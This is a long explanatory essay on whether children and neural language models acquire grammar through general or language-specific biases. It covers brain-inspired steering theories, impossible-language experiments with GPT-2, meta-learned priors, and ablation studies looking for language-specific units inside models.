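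The steering subsystem contains no concept as complicated as "friend" or "joke", so it can't directly reward anything to do with them. Byrnes suggests that its crude innate signals can become attached to such learned ideas through parts of the learning subsystem he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but safe, like tickling. An assessor that learns to predict laughter will come to respond to more and more abstract cases of harmless alarm, eventually including puns.

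Songbirds offer a parallel in communication. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises for weeks. Some of its nerve cells signal whether each note came out closer to the remembered song than expected. The bird is born with the drive to match the song it learns.

Newborns prefer speech to artificial sounds of similar pitch and timing, though at first they like monkey calls just as much. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, Mandarin speakers played with and read to American nine-month-olds over twelve sessions. Afterwards, the infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds that infants raised with English normally stop telling apart. Infants who got the same material from a video or a sound recording showed no measurable learning. A learner that only collected statistics should have learned from the recordings too, so something about a person's presence apparently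 triggers or directs the learning.

Byrnes's theory as a whole is still speculative. The *Asterisk* essay cites supporting evidence. For example, an unusually large share of the distinct cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect the innate complexity to be. But nobody has identified the assessors, and by the essay's estimate, testing the details would take very large brain-mapping projects.

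If the theory is roughly right, children learn language by general means and are born with motives for applying them to speech. Even those motives have more to do with people than with grammar. This could explain why children in all cultures learn to talk and chimpanzees don't, but not how children learn to form questions from sentences containing phrases like "the man who is tall". An interest in voices gives a child more sentences to learn from, but it doesn't favour one rule for forming questions over another. The preference for rules based on phrases would still have to come from somewhere else, whether simplicity, the structure of thought or an inherited assumption.

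Cannell saw the success of artificial networks as support for the universal learning hypothesis, and concluded that simple designs with general learning methods were a path to human-level AI, perhaps the only practical one. Byrnes expects that today's language models will not lead to truly general intelligence, and that researchers will end up with something closer to the brain, which learns continually and has a built-in steering system. Such a machine's safety would depend on finding steering signals that make it care about people. *Asterisk* suggests studying how the brain produces human kindness, but notes that the findings might not apply to a superintelligent machine, and that Byrnes's model would be of little use to AI safety researchers if language models turn out to be enough.

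Language models learn grammar with a training goal that has nothing to do with voices, faces or company. This doesn't count against Byrnes's account of children, because engineers give a language model only text, whereas a baby has to pick speech out of everything else going on in the room.

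## In what sense is an artificial neural network a general learner?

Language models learn to produce grammatical sentences although nobody gives them rules of grammar. If a network can do this, perhaps children also learn grammar without a mechanism specialized for it. In this argument, the network counts as a general learner, but whether it is one depends on what "general" means.

Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt distinguish four meanings in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*:

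- The learner has no bias, so it is no readier to learn one language than another.
- It can learn any language if it gets enough data.
- It is a default, the kind of learner someone would get by taking a design off the shelf without much thought about the task.
- It is domain-general, and learns language by the same means as it learns other things.

### Learning without a bias

Suppose a learner has to work out which strings of the letters A and B belong to an invented language. A teacher says that AB and AABB belong and that BA and ABB do not, then asks about AAABBB, ABAB, BBAA and AAB. Each of these four new strings may or may not belong, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of answers, all consistent with what the teacher said.

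A learner with no bias has no reason to favour any of the 16, so it can only guess. Whatever it guesses, all four answers are right in one of the 16 cases, three are right in four cases, two in six cases, one in four cases and none in one case. The average is

(1 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 16 = 2,

which is what tossing a coin would achieve.

A learner that favors simple rules might infer that the language consists of some As followed by the same number of Bs, and accept only AAABBB. Another might infer that a string must start with A and contain as many As as Bs, and accept ABAB too. Averaged over all 16 cases, these learners also get two answers right. They do better than a coin flip only if the languages they are given tend to follow the kind of rule they favor. A learner with no bias is therefore not especially powerful, since it can never do better than repeat what it has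 seen.

Networks get some of their biases from their design. Chemla and Nefdt cite a 2021 study in which Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on the same examples, which fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear-order rule. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, tended towards the hierarchical rule. So did some older networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of its input. Similar networks without attention tended towards the linear rule. The training goal also matters. Futrell and Mahowald note that networks trained only to turn statements into questions learned a linear rule in one study, while networks trained on the same sentences with a more realistic goal learned the hierarchical one.

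A learner can have strong biases and still be able to learn any language eventually. It might need a hundred examples of one language and a million of another. Mathematicians have studied this kind of learner since 1967, when E. Mark Gold worked out conditions that guarantee a learner will eventually arrive at the right language. But such results allow the learner unlimited data and cover only certain collections of languages. Children learn a language in a few years, so the amount of data they need matters.

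### Designs that engineers selected

Companies and universities arrived at today's language models by trying an enormous number of designs, keeping the ones that scored best on standard tests, and building the next ones from those. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to natural selection. This selection determines which designs people go on to train, while training adjusts the weights of a single network. If a learner picked at random learned English as children do, learning English would seem to need no special preparation. A language model's success is weaker evidence for that, because its design was selected.

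Many of the standard tests check grammar, for instance whether a network gives a higher probability to "The keys are here" than to "The keys is here". When engineers drop designs that fail such a test, the remaining networks pass partly because they were selected for it, even if no one trained them on it. Their success is then weak evidence of how much bias it takes to learn a language, just as a racehorse's speed is weak evidence of how fast horses run in general. Chemla and Nefdt think researchers would need to draw learners at random from those with no special bias towards language, and show that these learners still learn as people do from the same input. They know of no attempt to do this, and it isn't clear how anyone would define the collection to draw from.

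This is a good reason not to call language models default learners, but it doesn't show that selection has given them biases useful only for language. Engineers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation, but Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also credit it with much of the later progress in computer vision, where a design suited only to language should have done badly.

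### When is a network specific to language?

According to Chemla and Nefdt, a domain-specific network would have to learn other kinds of data in a different way, perhaps with different weights or a different structure. Engineers used to choose a design to suit the data, mostly recurrent networks for language, which read a text piece by piece and carry a summary forward, and convolutional networks for images, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture. Now they often use transformers for both and adjust the weights by the same procedure. By Chemla and Nefdt's test, a transformer is domain-general when training begins. They themselves are more cautious, because one large network might contain two that work separately. But unless its designers had built in that division, the network would have acquired it by learning.

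In a 2026 commentary on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz challenged the distinction between domain-specific and domain-general learning. A network's biases depend on its architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, and suit some tasks better than others. Rawski and Heinz concluded that the biases people call domain-general are just another kind of domain-specific bias. They added that every learner can consider only a fixed range of hypotheses.

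Futrell and Mahowald reply that if dependence on architecture makes a learner domain-specific, every learner is domain-specific and the term is trivial. Cognitive scientists normally call a learner domain-general if its biases do not confine it to one subject, and a network's biases do not confine it to language. Futrell and Mahowald seem right about what "domain-general" means. A preference for short rules might help more with grammar than with faces, but a learner that applies it to both is learning both by the same means. But Rawski and Heinz have a point about explanation. Calling a bias "general" doesn't explain why it should suit language, which researchers have to find out for each bias.

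The exchange also concerned the difference between hard and soft biases. A hard constraint rules out a hypothesis, while a soft one only makes it less likely. Some of Chomsky's theories held that children have hard constraints, so that learning a grammar is like setting a small number of switches. Large networks have few hard constraints that matter in practice. They can memorise thousands of pictures with random labels, so they can evidently represent almost any pattern. Yet they usually generalise sensibly from correctly labelled pictures, which must be mostly due to soft preferences. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases children need could be softer, and broader in origin, than many linguists assumed, though they accept that some may still be innate and specific to language.

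### Impossible versions of English

Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as human ones. They linked to a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of ordinary text, including reversed sentences. The networks still made verbs agree with their subjects very accurately.

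In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on a larger scale. They wrote programs that turned English into twelve impossible languages, and made three versions that stayed close to English for comparison. The programs worked on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model takes as input. For example, GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

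| Rule | What "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." becomes |
|---|---|
| Shuffle every sentence at random | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Shuffle each group of three tokens in the same way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Put every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse everything after a random point, marked R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
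| Put the verb's singular marker, S, four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

Another rule shuffled sentences according to their length, applying one fixed reordering to every nine-token sentence and another to every ten-token sentence. The rule about four words is closest to the impossible rules that researchers have taught people, such as Epun's rule about the third word of a sentence.

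For each language, the researchers trained five copies of the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch, each with different random starting weights. The training text was about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child might encounter, and each network went through it ten to twelve times.

They then measured how well each network predicted new sentences in its own language. The usual measure is perplexity,

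perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits).

A network with an average surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Ordinary English had lower perplexity than any of its shuffled versions throughout training. Random shuffling produced the highest perplexity, followed by shuffling according to sentence length and then shuffling within groups, where smaller groups produced lower perplexity. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their English-like comparison, and the languages with displaced verb markers differed only slightly from theirs.

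Perplexity averages over everything in a sentence, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the verb markers separately. The networks predicted a marker best when it came straight after the verb. They also learned to predict it four places later, but less reliably, and they did better when the places were counted in tokens than in words. People don't divide sentences into GPT-2's tokens, so the advantage for tokens has no obvious human counterpart.

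The researchers also tested how the networks kept track of singular and plural. They gave a network the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject, replaced the network's activity at one point with activity from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether it now predicted a plural marker. Repeating this across the network showed that the information stayed at the subject's position for about the first three layers, then moved to the position just before the marker. Networks trained on the counting rules ended up with the same arrangement as those trained on the natural rule, but took longer.

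Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference for English to what they call information locality. In human languages, words that help predict one another tend to be close together. A network that learns by predicting the next token from the preceding ones does well when the useful clues are nearby, and shuffling scatters them. If this is right, the bias is not specific to language, since in a melody, too, the best clues to the next note are often the last few notes.

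### How much harder should an impossible language be?

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, so the network naturally does badly. Shuffling by sentence length gives the network a different random language to learn for each length. Every learner must do badly at something, as the example with 16 sets of answers illustrates, so Bowers and Mitchell find these failures uninformative. They do find it informative that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

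They are right about random shuffling. The nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence can come in 9! = 362,880 orders. If English allows only one of them, shuffling adds log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits, to the sentence's surprisal. This is roughly 2 bits per token, which would quadruple even a perfect learner's perplexity. GPT-2's high perplexity on the shuffled language is therefore not evidence about its biases.

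The reversed languages and those with displaced markers are a better test. Someone who knows the rule can turn each sentence back into its English-like counterpart, so a perfect learner would predict both versions equally well. If a network does worse on the altered version, the cause must be how it learns. But Kallini and colleagues found the smallest differences for these languages.

Futrell and Mahowald, who both helped write the original study, reply that all the impossible languages were harder to learn than English, including those Bowers and Mitchell call easy. They also deny that a network has to fail at impossible languages to be informative about human ones. They note that people in Musso's study learned impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as real ones.

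Both sides describe the results accurately. GPT-2 does not learn all these languages equally easily, so the claim by Chomsky and his colleagues is false as stated. But GPT-2's slight delay in learning a counting rule shows a much weaker bias than the one they attribute to children. Musso tested adults, and nobody knows how long the delay would be in a child.

Tim Hunter raised a more specific objection in 2025. Linguists call counting rules impossible because such rules ignore phrases, so a test should compare a counting rule with one that refers to phrases. In Kallini and colleagues' comparison, the natural rule put the marker straight after the verb, which one can also describe as counting to zero. The rules differed in how far they put the marker from the verb, so a network that merely preferred short distances would produce the same result.

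A fairer test would keep the distances similar. One language could put the marker after the verb's object and another could put it four words after the verb. In the sentence about the bookshelf, the two rules agree because "his very messy bookshelf" has four words. In "He cleans his shelf every morning", the phrase rule would put the marker after "shelf" and the counting rule would put it after "morning". If a network learned the phrase rule more easily across many such sentences, it would have a bias towards phrases, which is what the dispute is about.

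*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects to Kallini and colleagues' ranking of the languages from less to more impossible. They did not say how many rules of human language each one breaks, or how badly, and without this the order is arbitrary. They acknowledged that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. The objection weakens any claim that GPT-2's difficulties increase with impossibility, but it does not affect comparisons of a single altered language with English.

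### More languages

English might be unusual, so later studies started from other languages. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on twelve languages from four families. The network mostly learned the real version of a language more easily than its impossible versions. But some real languages were harder for it than impossible versions of other languages, so perplexity alone could not be used to determine whether an unfamiliar language was a possible human one.

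*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested a wider set of languages and alterations and reached a more negative conclusion, finding that in most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart about equally easily. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found an advantage for natural language, but with only one network per condition. It reported both loss and perplexity, which adds little because each can be calculated from the other.

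Tianyang Xu and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are implausible rather than impossible, with word orders that go against common tendencies among human languages. They rearranged English and Japanese sentences to create such languages, and networks often learned the altered versions more slowly. As Bowers and Mitchell point out, Xu and colleagues warned that their programs might have made mistakes in rearranging the sentences. Such mistakes would make a text harder to predict, whatever its word order.

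These studies indicate fairly consistently that GPT-2 has a mild bias toward some properties of human languages, especially keeping related words together, but no general bias against languages that people supposedly cannot learn.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest using such results to improve the networks. Researchers would start with clear examples of possible and impossible languages, find out which ones a network tells apart, and change its design so that it tells more of them apart. For example, a transformer can in effect remember every word in a long passage perfectly. Limiting its memory might strengthen its preference for nearby clues and make it more like a human learner. Each successful change would suggest a hypothesis about people. In this case, the hypothesis would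 be that limited memory helps explain why human languages keep related words close together.

The proposal is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but it makes Chemla and Nefdt's warning about selection more pressing. If researchers keep redesigning a network until it has trouble with the same languages as people, that trouble is no longer evidence that the human pattern arises by default. They would need to test the finished network on languages they did not use in the redesign.

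Chemla and Nefdt also describe one way language models go beyond human languages even when they train only on ordinary text. Researchers can search for nonsense strings that make a model name a country's capital more reliably than a plain English question does. The model has in effect learned to respond to a code that no English speaker would recognise, which shows that networks generalise from English in ways people do not. But the comparison is uneven, because researchers find these strings with an automated search that uses the network's weights, and nobody can search a human brain that way.

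### Distilling a preference for simple grammars

Researchers can give a network a bias and see what difference it makes, instead of asking which biases it already has. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this with a preference for simple grammars. They published the final version in 2025.

They first defined the preference mathematically. A program builds descriptions of artificial languages from a small set of operations, such as joining two strings, choosing between them or repeating one any number of times. Descriptions with fewer operations are more probable. This gives each language a prior probability, which is its probability before the learner has seen any examples.

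The researchers then used the program to generate thousands of languages and trained a network on one after another. They used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. For each language, they made a copy of the network, trained it on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original's starting weights so that a new copy would have done better on the test. If *w* stands for the starting weights, training the copy by one small step gives

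*w*′ = *w* − *a*∇*E*(*w*),

where *E* is the error on the training strings, ∇*E* shows how the error changes with each weight, and *a* sets the size of the step. Ordinary training would keep *w*′. This procedure, known as meta-learning, instead changes *w* so that the error of *w*′ on the test strings becomes smaller. The network is learning where to start from.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages that they had kept out of this preparation. It needed about as many examples as a program that calculated with explicit grammars, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network of the same design. The program took between a minute and a week to learn a language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

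The network could also learn from real English, which would have been impractical for the explicit program. The researchers trained it on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children.

| English training text | Units in each layer | Perplexity, ordinary network | Perplexity, prepared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8.5 million words | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
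| One thirty-second, about 270,000 words | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The preparation lowered perplexity by less than half a per cent with all the text, by about 3 per cent with half the text, and by 11 per cent in the best case, a small network with very little text. The gain did not always increase as the text shrank, although one would expect a bias to matter most when data are scarce. Large networks with very little text gained almost nothing, perhaps because they needed more English to adapt a preparation based on strings of a few symbols.

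The preparation also helped with some constructions more than others. The network became better at sentences with repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as one would expect from practice with languages that contain repetition. When the researchers left out the items about repeated structure from one set of grammar tests, the network chose the right sentence 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.2 per cent for the ordinary network.

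*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the network acquired a prior at all. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the evidence throughout learning, but this network only starts from favourable weights. Once it begins on a new language, nothing in its training goal favours simple grammars. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for longer, the network's predictions for new strings got worse as it fitted the training strings more closely.

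They also tested whether the network had learned the rule behind AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on. After 1,000 examples, in which the longest string had 16 As, it correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As. Beyond that, it predicted the end too soon. Training on 100,000 examples raised the limit only to 45. The program with explicit grammars had learned the rule itself, which has no limit. McCoy and Griffiths had missed the difference because their score covered only the 25 most common strings.

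This criticism is convincing about the word "prior" but less damaging to the practical result. In the language Well and colleagues used, the chance of a string having more than 38 As is (2/3)³⁸, or about one in five million, so the network behaved correctly on nearly every string it was likely to meet. It also handled strings much longer than its longest example. But a learner that truly preferred simple rules would have continued the pattern without needing examples of long strings, and the method was supposed to provide that preference.

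The experiment does not show that useful biases must be specific to language. McCoy and Griffiths took operations such as repetition and choice from formal descriptions of grammar, but these also occur in music and in plans of action. They offer the method as a way to compare proposals about children's biases, and do not suggest that children acquire those biases by practising on thousands of artificial languages. Researchers could give one network a general preference for simplicity and another a detailed set of grammatical expectations, train both on what children hear, and see which makes more childlike generalisations.

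### Brackets and music before English

A simpler way to give a network a bias is to train it on something else first. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of brackets and then on ordinary text. In these strings every opening bracket is matched by a closing bracket later on, as in "( [ ] )". English words can also depend on words some distance away, as "are" depends on "keys" in "The keys to the old cabinet are here".

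Training on brackets first let a network with about a billion weights reach the same loss with 33 per cent fewer tokens than the roughly 1.6 billion tokens of text it would otherwise have trained on. The network also did better on tests of grammar. An equal amount of extra English would have helped less than the brackets did. Some of the attention mechanisms that formed during the bracket training remained important when the network later processed English grammar.

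Strings of brackets have no words, meanings or speakers, so a learner can acquire a bias that helps with English from material that isn't language. However, Hu and colleagues chose the strings because they share a property with language, and other artificial languages helped less. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner would acquire this bias from just any experience.

In an earlier study, published in 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained LSTMs on existing piano music or computer code, then tested how well they could predict Spanish after adjusting only the part that represents individual words. Both kinds of training helped, although music and Spanish have no symbols in common. Training on paired brackets also helped, about as much when the pairs did not have to nest inside one another as when they did. The networks may therefore have learned to use earlier items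 to predict later ones, rather than anything as specific as phrase structure.

We would expect this kind of transfer if some biases useful for language are domain-general. A child who has learned that events have parts, or that a tune returns to its opening, might also find sentences easier to learn. But the study tested networks, and no one has shown that children transfer such expectations from music to grammar.

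### The amount of data

Children learn from much less language than most networks do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child hears between 10 million and 100 million words, while large language models routinely train on trillions of tokens. A trillion is ten thousand times the upper estimate. When researchers train language models on only as much text as a child hears, the models perform much worse. Even with the one-third saving from brackets, the network needed several times more text than a child hears.

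Griffiths and colleagues infer that networks trained from scratch lack humanlike biases. Bowers and Mitchell go further and take the gap as a sign that children have innate biases for learning language. We can't tell from the gap alone which kind of bias is missing. Children may have expectations about grammar, but they also have expectations about objects, causes and other people, and they can usually see what a speaker is talking about. A network trained only on text might need more of it to make up for lacking any of these.

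Chemla and Nefdt also raise the possibility that a network's enormous training partly stands in for evolution. If so, it would be a mistake to compare all of that training with one childhood, since some of it would correspond to what earlier generations passed on in their genes. The idea is hard to test because nothing distinguishes the training that replaces evolution from the training that replaces learning.

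Learning in the same order as children would be better evidence than reaching a similar result. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues found some overlap. Language models learned to make verbs agree with subjects in simple statements before questions or clauses inside other clauses, and children go through these stages in the same order. But simple statements are common and short, so almost any learner might master them first. The order could come from the language rather than from anything networks and children share.

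A single network can refute the claim that no learner could acquire some piece of grammar from text without innate knowledge of it, even if engineers selected the network's design and trained it on more words than any child could hear. If the network learns the grammar without such knowledge, then the text contains the necessary information, and a learner with the network's biases can extract it. To show that children do the same, researchers must also establish that children receive that information and use it. Hobbs and McCoy addressed the first requirement for verb agreement by comparing their networks' training sentences with speech to children. Finding out whether children use the information requires experiments with children.

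## Do language models develop separate parts for language?

Chemla and Nefdt pointed out in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that one large network could contain two smaller ones and a switch that sends each input to the right one. A language model that can do both grammar and arithmetic might therefore handle them separately. In 2024 they thought there was very little anyone could say for or against such a division in a real model, and that much the same was true of modules in the brain.

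But in a model, unlike in a brain, researchers can record the activity of every unit. They can also carry out ablations, switching off chosen units or replacing their activity to see which abilities suffer, which they can't do in a brain. Several groups have used these methods to look for parts of language models that serve only language.

### Borrowing a test from brain imaging

A localiser is a quick test that finds a person's language areas by comparing brain activity for sentences and for strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in 18 language models and picked out the units whose activity differed most. Setting those units to zero badly damaged the models' language, while setting random units to zero did not. The chosen units also predicted activity in people's language areas better than random units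 did.

This shows that the units matter for language. Researchers would also have to find that other abilities survive without them to show that they serve only language. Martin Schrimpf, a member of the team, compared the damaged models, which produced gibberish, with stroke patients who lose language and little else. But he told Petersen (2025), writing for the Swiss university EPFL, that the team had not tested whether the models kept all their other abilities.

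Hanna and colleagues object that the damage may have had little to do with language. Language models contain a few units whose activity is up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. The activity of these units is likely to differ greatly between almost any two kinds of text, so the localiser would tend to select them. Models also depend heavily on these units, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Setting them to zero could therefore damage the model for reasons unrelated to language. A comparison with random units would not reveal this, because a random selection would contain few of these highly active units.

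The localiser did worse with other abilities. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 16 models, five of which also process images, in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. To find units for thinking about other minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the most active 1 per cent of units, the least active 1 per cent or a random 1 per cent to zero.

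Removing the most active units did no more damage than the other two choices. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the *least* active units did the most damage. Removing the units identified using sums also hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than removing the units identified using belief stories. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their comparisons were too narrow, since the sums involved only addition and subtraction. But a unit, like a brain area, can also be active during a task without contributing to the answer.

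### Measuring what a unit contributes

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that takes account of both activity and contribution. It is called attribution patching, and it starts with two prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Each unit gets a score,

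attribution = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*,

where *z*₁ is the unit's activity on the first prompt and *z*₂ its activity on the second. The gradient, *g*, is the rate at which the network's preference for "are" over "is" rises as the unit's activity rises. These figures are invented:

| Unit | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *g* | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plurals and affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
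| Responds to plurals but hardly affects the verb | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| Affects the verb but responds equally to both prompts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

A method that looked only at differences in activity would choose the second unit, which contributes almost nothing.

The score estimates what would happen if the unit's activity on the first prompt changed to its value on the second. For the first unit, going from 3.0 to 0.5 should lower the preference for "are" by about 1.0. The estimate can be wrong because *g* describes the effect of a small change, and a large one may not have a proportional effect. But running the network on both prompts and working backwards once from the answer gives a score for every unit, whereas testing the units one by one would take more than a million runs.

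### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues assembled pairs of prompts for 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a network in the human brain. The eight language tasks included choosing between "himself" and "herself" and forming the plurals of invented nouns. Twenty tasks involved formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code, with pairs such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Nine tasks concerned the physical world, such as whether charcoal or a steel blade reflects the light of a torch. Nine were social, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

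The researchers tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights, and used only the pairs for which a model got both answers right. For each task they listed the 0.1 per cent of units with the highest scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. They then compared the lists for each pair of tasks:

overlap = units on both lists ÷ units on at least one list.

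The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 units, two tasks in the same domain share about 457 of them, and two tasks in different domains share about 117. Two random lists of 2,000 from a model with two million units would share about two. The domains are therefore far from completely separate, but tasks in the same domain share about four times as many important units as tasks in different domains.

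A computer program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without any information about the domains, largely reproduced the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then ablated the units most important for one task while the model did a different task. They replaced each unit's activity with what it would have been on the other version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

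| Domain of the ablated units | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs because it has so many tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance. Language units were the most selective. Disabling those for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks over 40 times as much as on tasks in other domains.

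The type of ablation affects these figures. Replacing a unit's activity with its activity from the other version of a prompt removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, using each unit's average activity instead reduced the loss on language tasks from 19.6 points to 6.2.

The swap also has no effect on a unit that responds identically to both versions. For example, a unit that helps the model read a question about a sum might respond the same way whether the first number is 132 or 130. Replacing the units' activity with its average, or setting it to zero, avoids this problem, and doing so lowered scores in the other domains by less than one point. This is better evidence that the model can reason without these units.

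But they may not be the only units that serve language. Han and colleagues scored units only at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, so their method was suited to finding units that determine the form of the next word. It could have missed units that process the grammar of earlier words, and a model surely needs some of these to understand a reasoning problem written in English.

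The researchers also asked one model how a rubber band that had spent days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set a larger set of language units to zero, the model described the physics correctly but in faulty grammar. When they set units for physical reasoning to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about rubber bands. Schrimpf's team had not done this kind of test, though this is a single example.

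### Shared words or shared reasoning?

Tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary, such as "glass" and "water" in physical questions or "pride" and "shame" in social ones. Units that only respond to such words might produce the same groups without doing any reasoning.

Han and colleagues checked this with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got 77 per cent of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would get 25 per cent. It did worse than chance because it tended to give the same answer to both versions of a question. Its units were divided between language and everything else, but showed little sign of separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 represents the meanings of common words, shared vocabulary does not seem to be enough to produce the groups. But larger models also represent meanings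 in more detail, so the comparison doesn't fully separate reasoning from knowledge of words.

In a second, more direct check, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, half the score for grouping by units. Tasks in the same domain still shared more units after a statistical adjustment for prompt similarity, but this effect was smallest when the adjustment used the whole-sentence measure. Similarity of meaning therefore probably explains part of the pattern. Format may explain some more, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples before the question.

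The choice of tasks is also a problem. The researchers assigned each task in advance to the brain network they expected it to engage, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a scanner. The grouping program did not use these assignments, but it could only group the tasks it was given. None of the tasks involves understanding a joke or following a conversation, which might draw on language units and social units together.

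Han and colleagues suggest using models to predict which brain networks a new task will engage. This could also test their conclusion, if researchers published the predictions before scanning anyone.

### Grammar and the use of language

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguished knowing the forms of a language from using it to reason, recall facts or understand people. They defined knowledge of the forms as whatever the brain's language network computes. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights and got more mixed results than Han did.

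They did not list the most important units for each task. They looked for its circuit, a small set of connections that can do nearly all the work by itself. To test a circuit for verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit its activity from "The key on the cabinet". They then calculated

faithfulness = (*m*_C − *m*₀) ÷ (*m* − *m*₀),

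where *m* is the intact model's preference for "are", *m*₀ its preference on the altered prompt, and *m*_C its preference when only the circuit has the original activity. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, faithfulness is 1.2 ÷ 1.4, or about 86 per cent. The researchers required at least 85.

Circuits for two tasks about the forms of language typically overlapped by 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when one of the tasks was instead about using language, for example to remember which box contained an apple. The difference should be larger if models have a single network for language. Arithmetic in pure symbols also overlapped slightly with grammar, so asking every question in words does not fully explain the overlap. Much of the overlap came from the feed-forward blocks, groups of units that process each position in the text separately, because every circuit included all of them.

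The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one language-form task typically recovered 11 per cent of the model's performance on another. Between the two kinds of task, the figure was 1 per cent in one direction and 5 per cent in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the language-form tasks fell into one group. But 11 per cent is low, so even these tasks mostly depend on different connections.

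The disagreement with Han may be partly due to the choice of language tasks. Five of Han's eight test agreement, as in "this hat" and "these hats", and a sixth requires the singular or plural of an invented noun. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different kinds of agreement use the same units. Han's language units could therefore be mainly units for agreement, which is much narrower than language. Hanna's five language-form tasks were more varied.

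The two studies also counted different things. A circuit has to include everything a task needs, whereas Han and colleagues listed only the units at the very top of the ranking. When they made their lists longer, the domains looked less separate:

| Share of units on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
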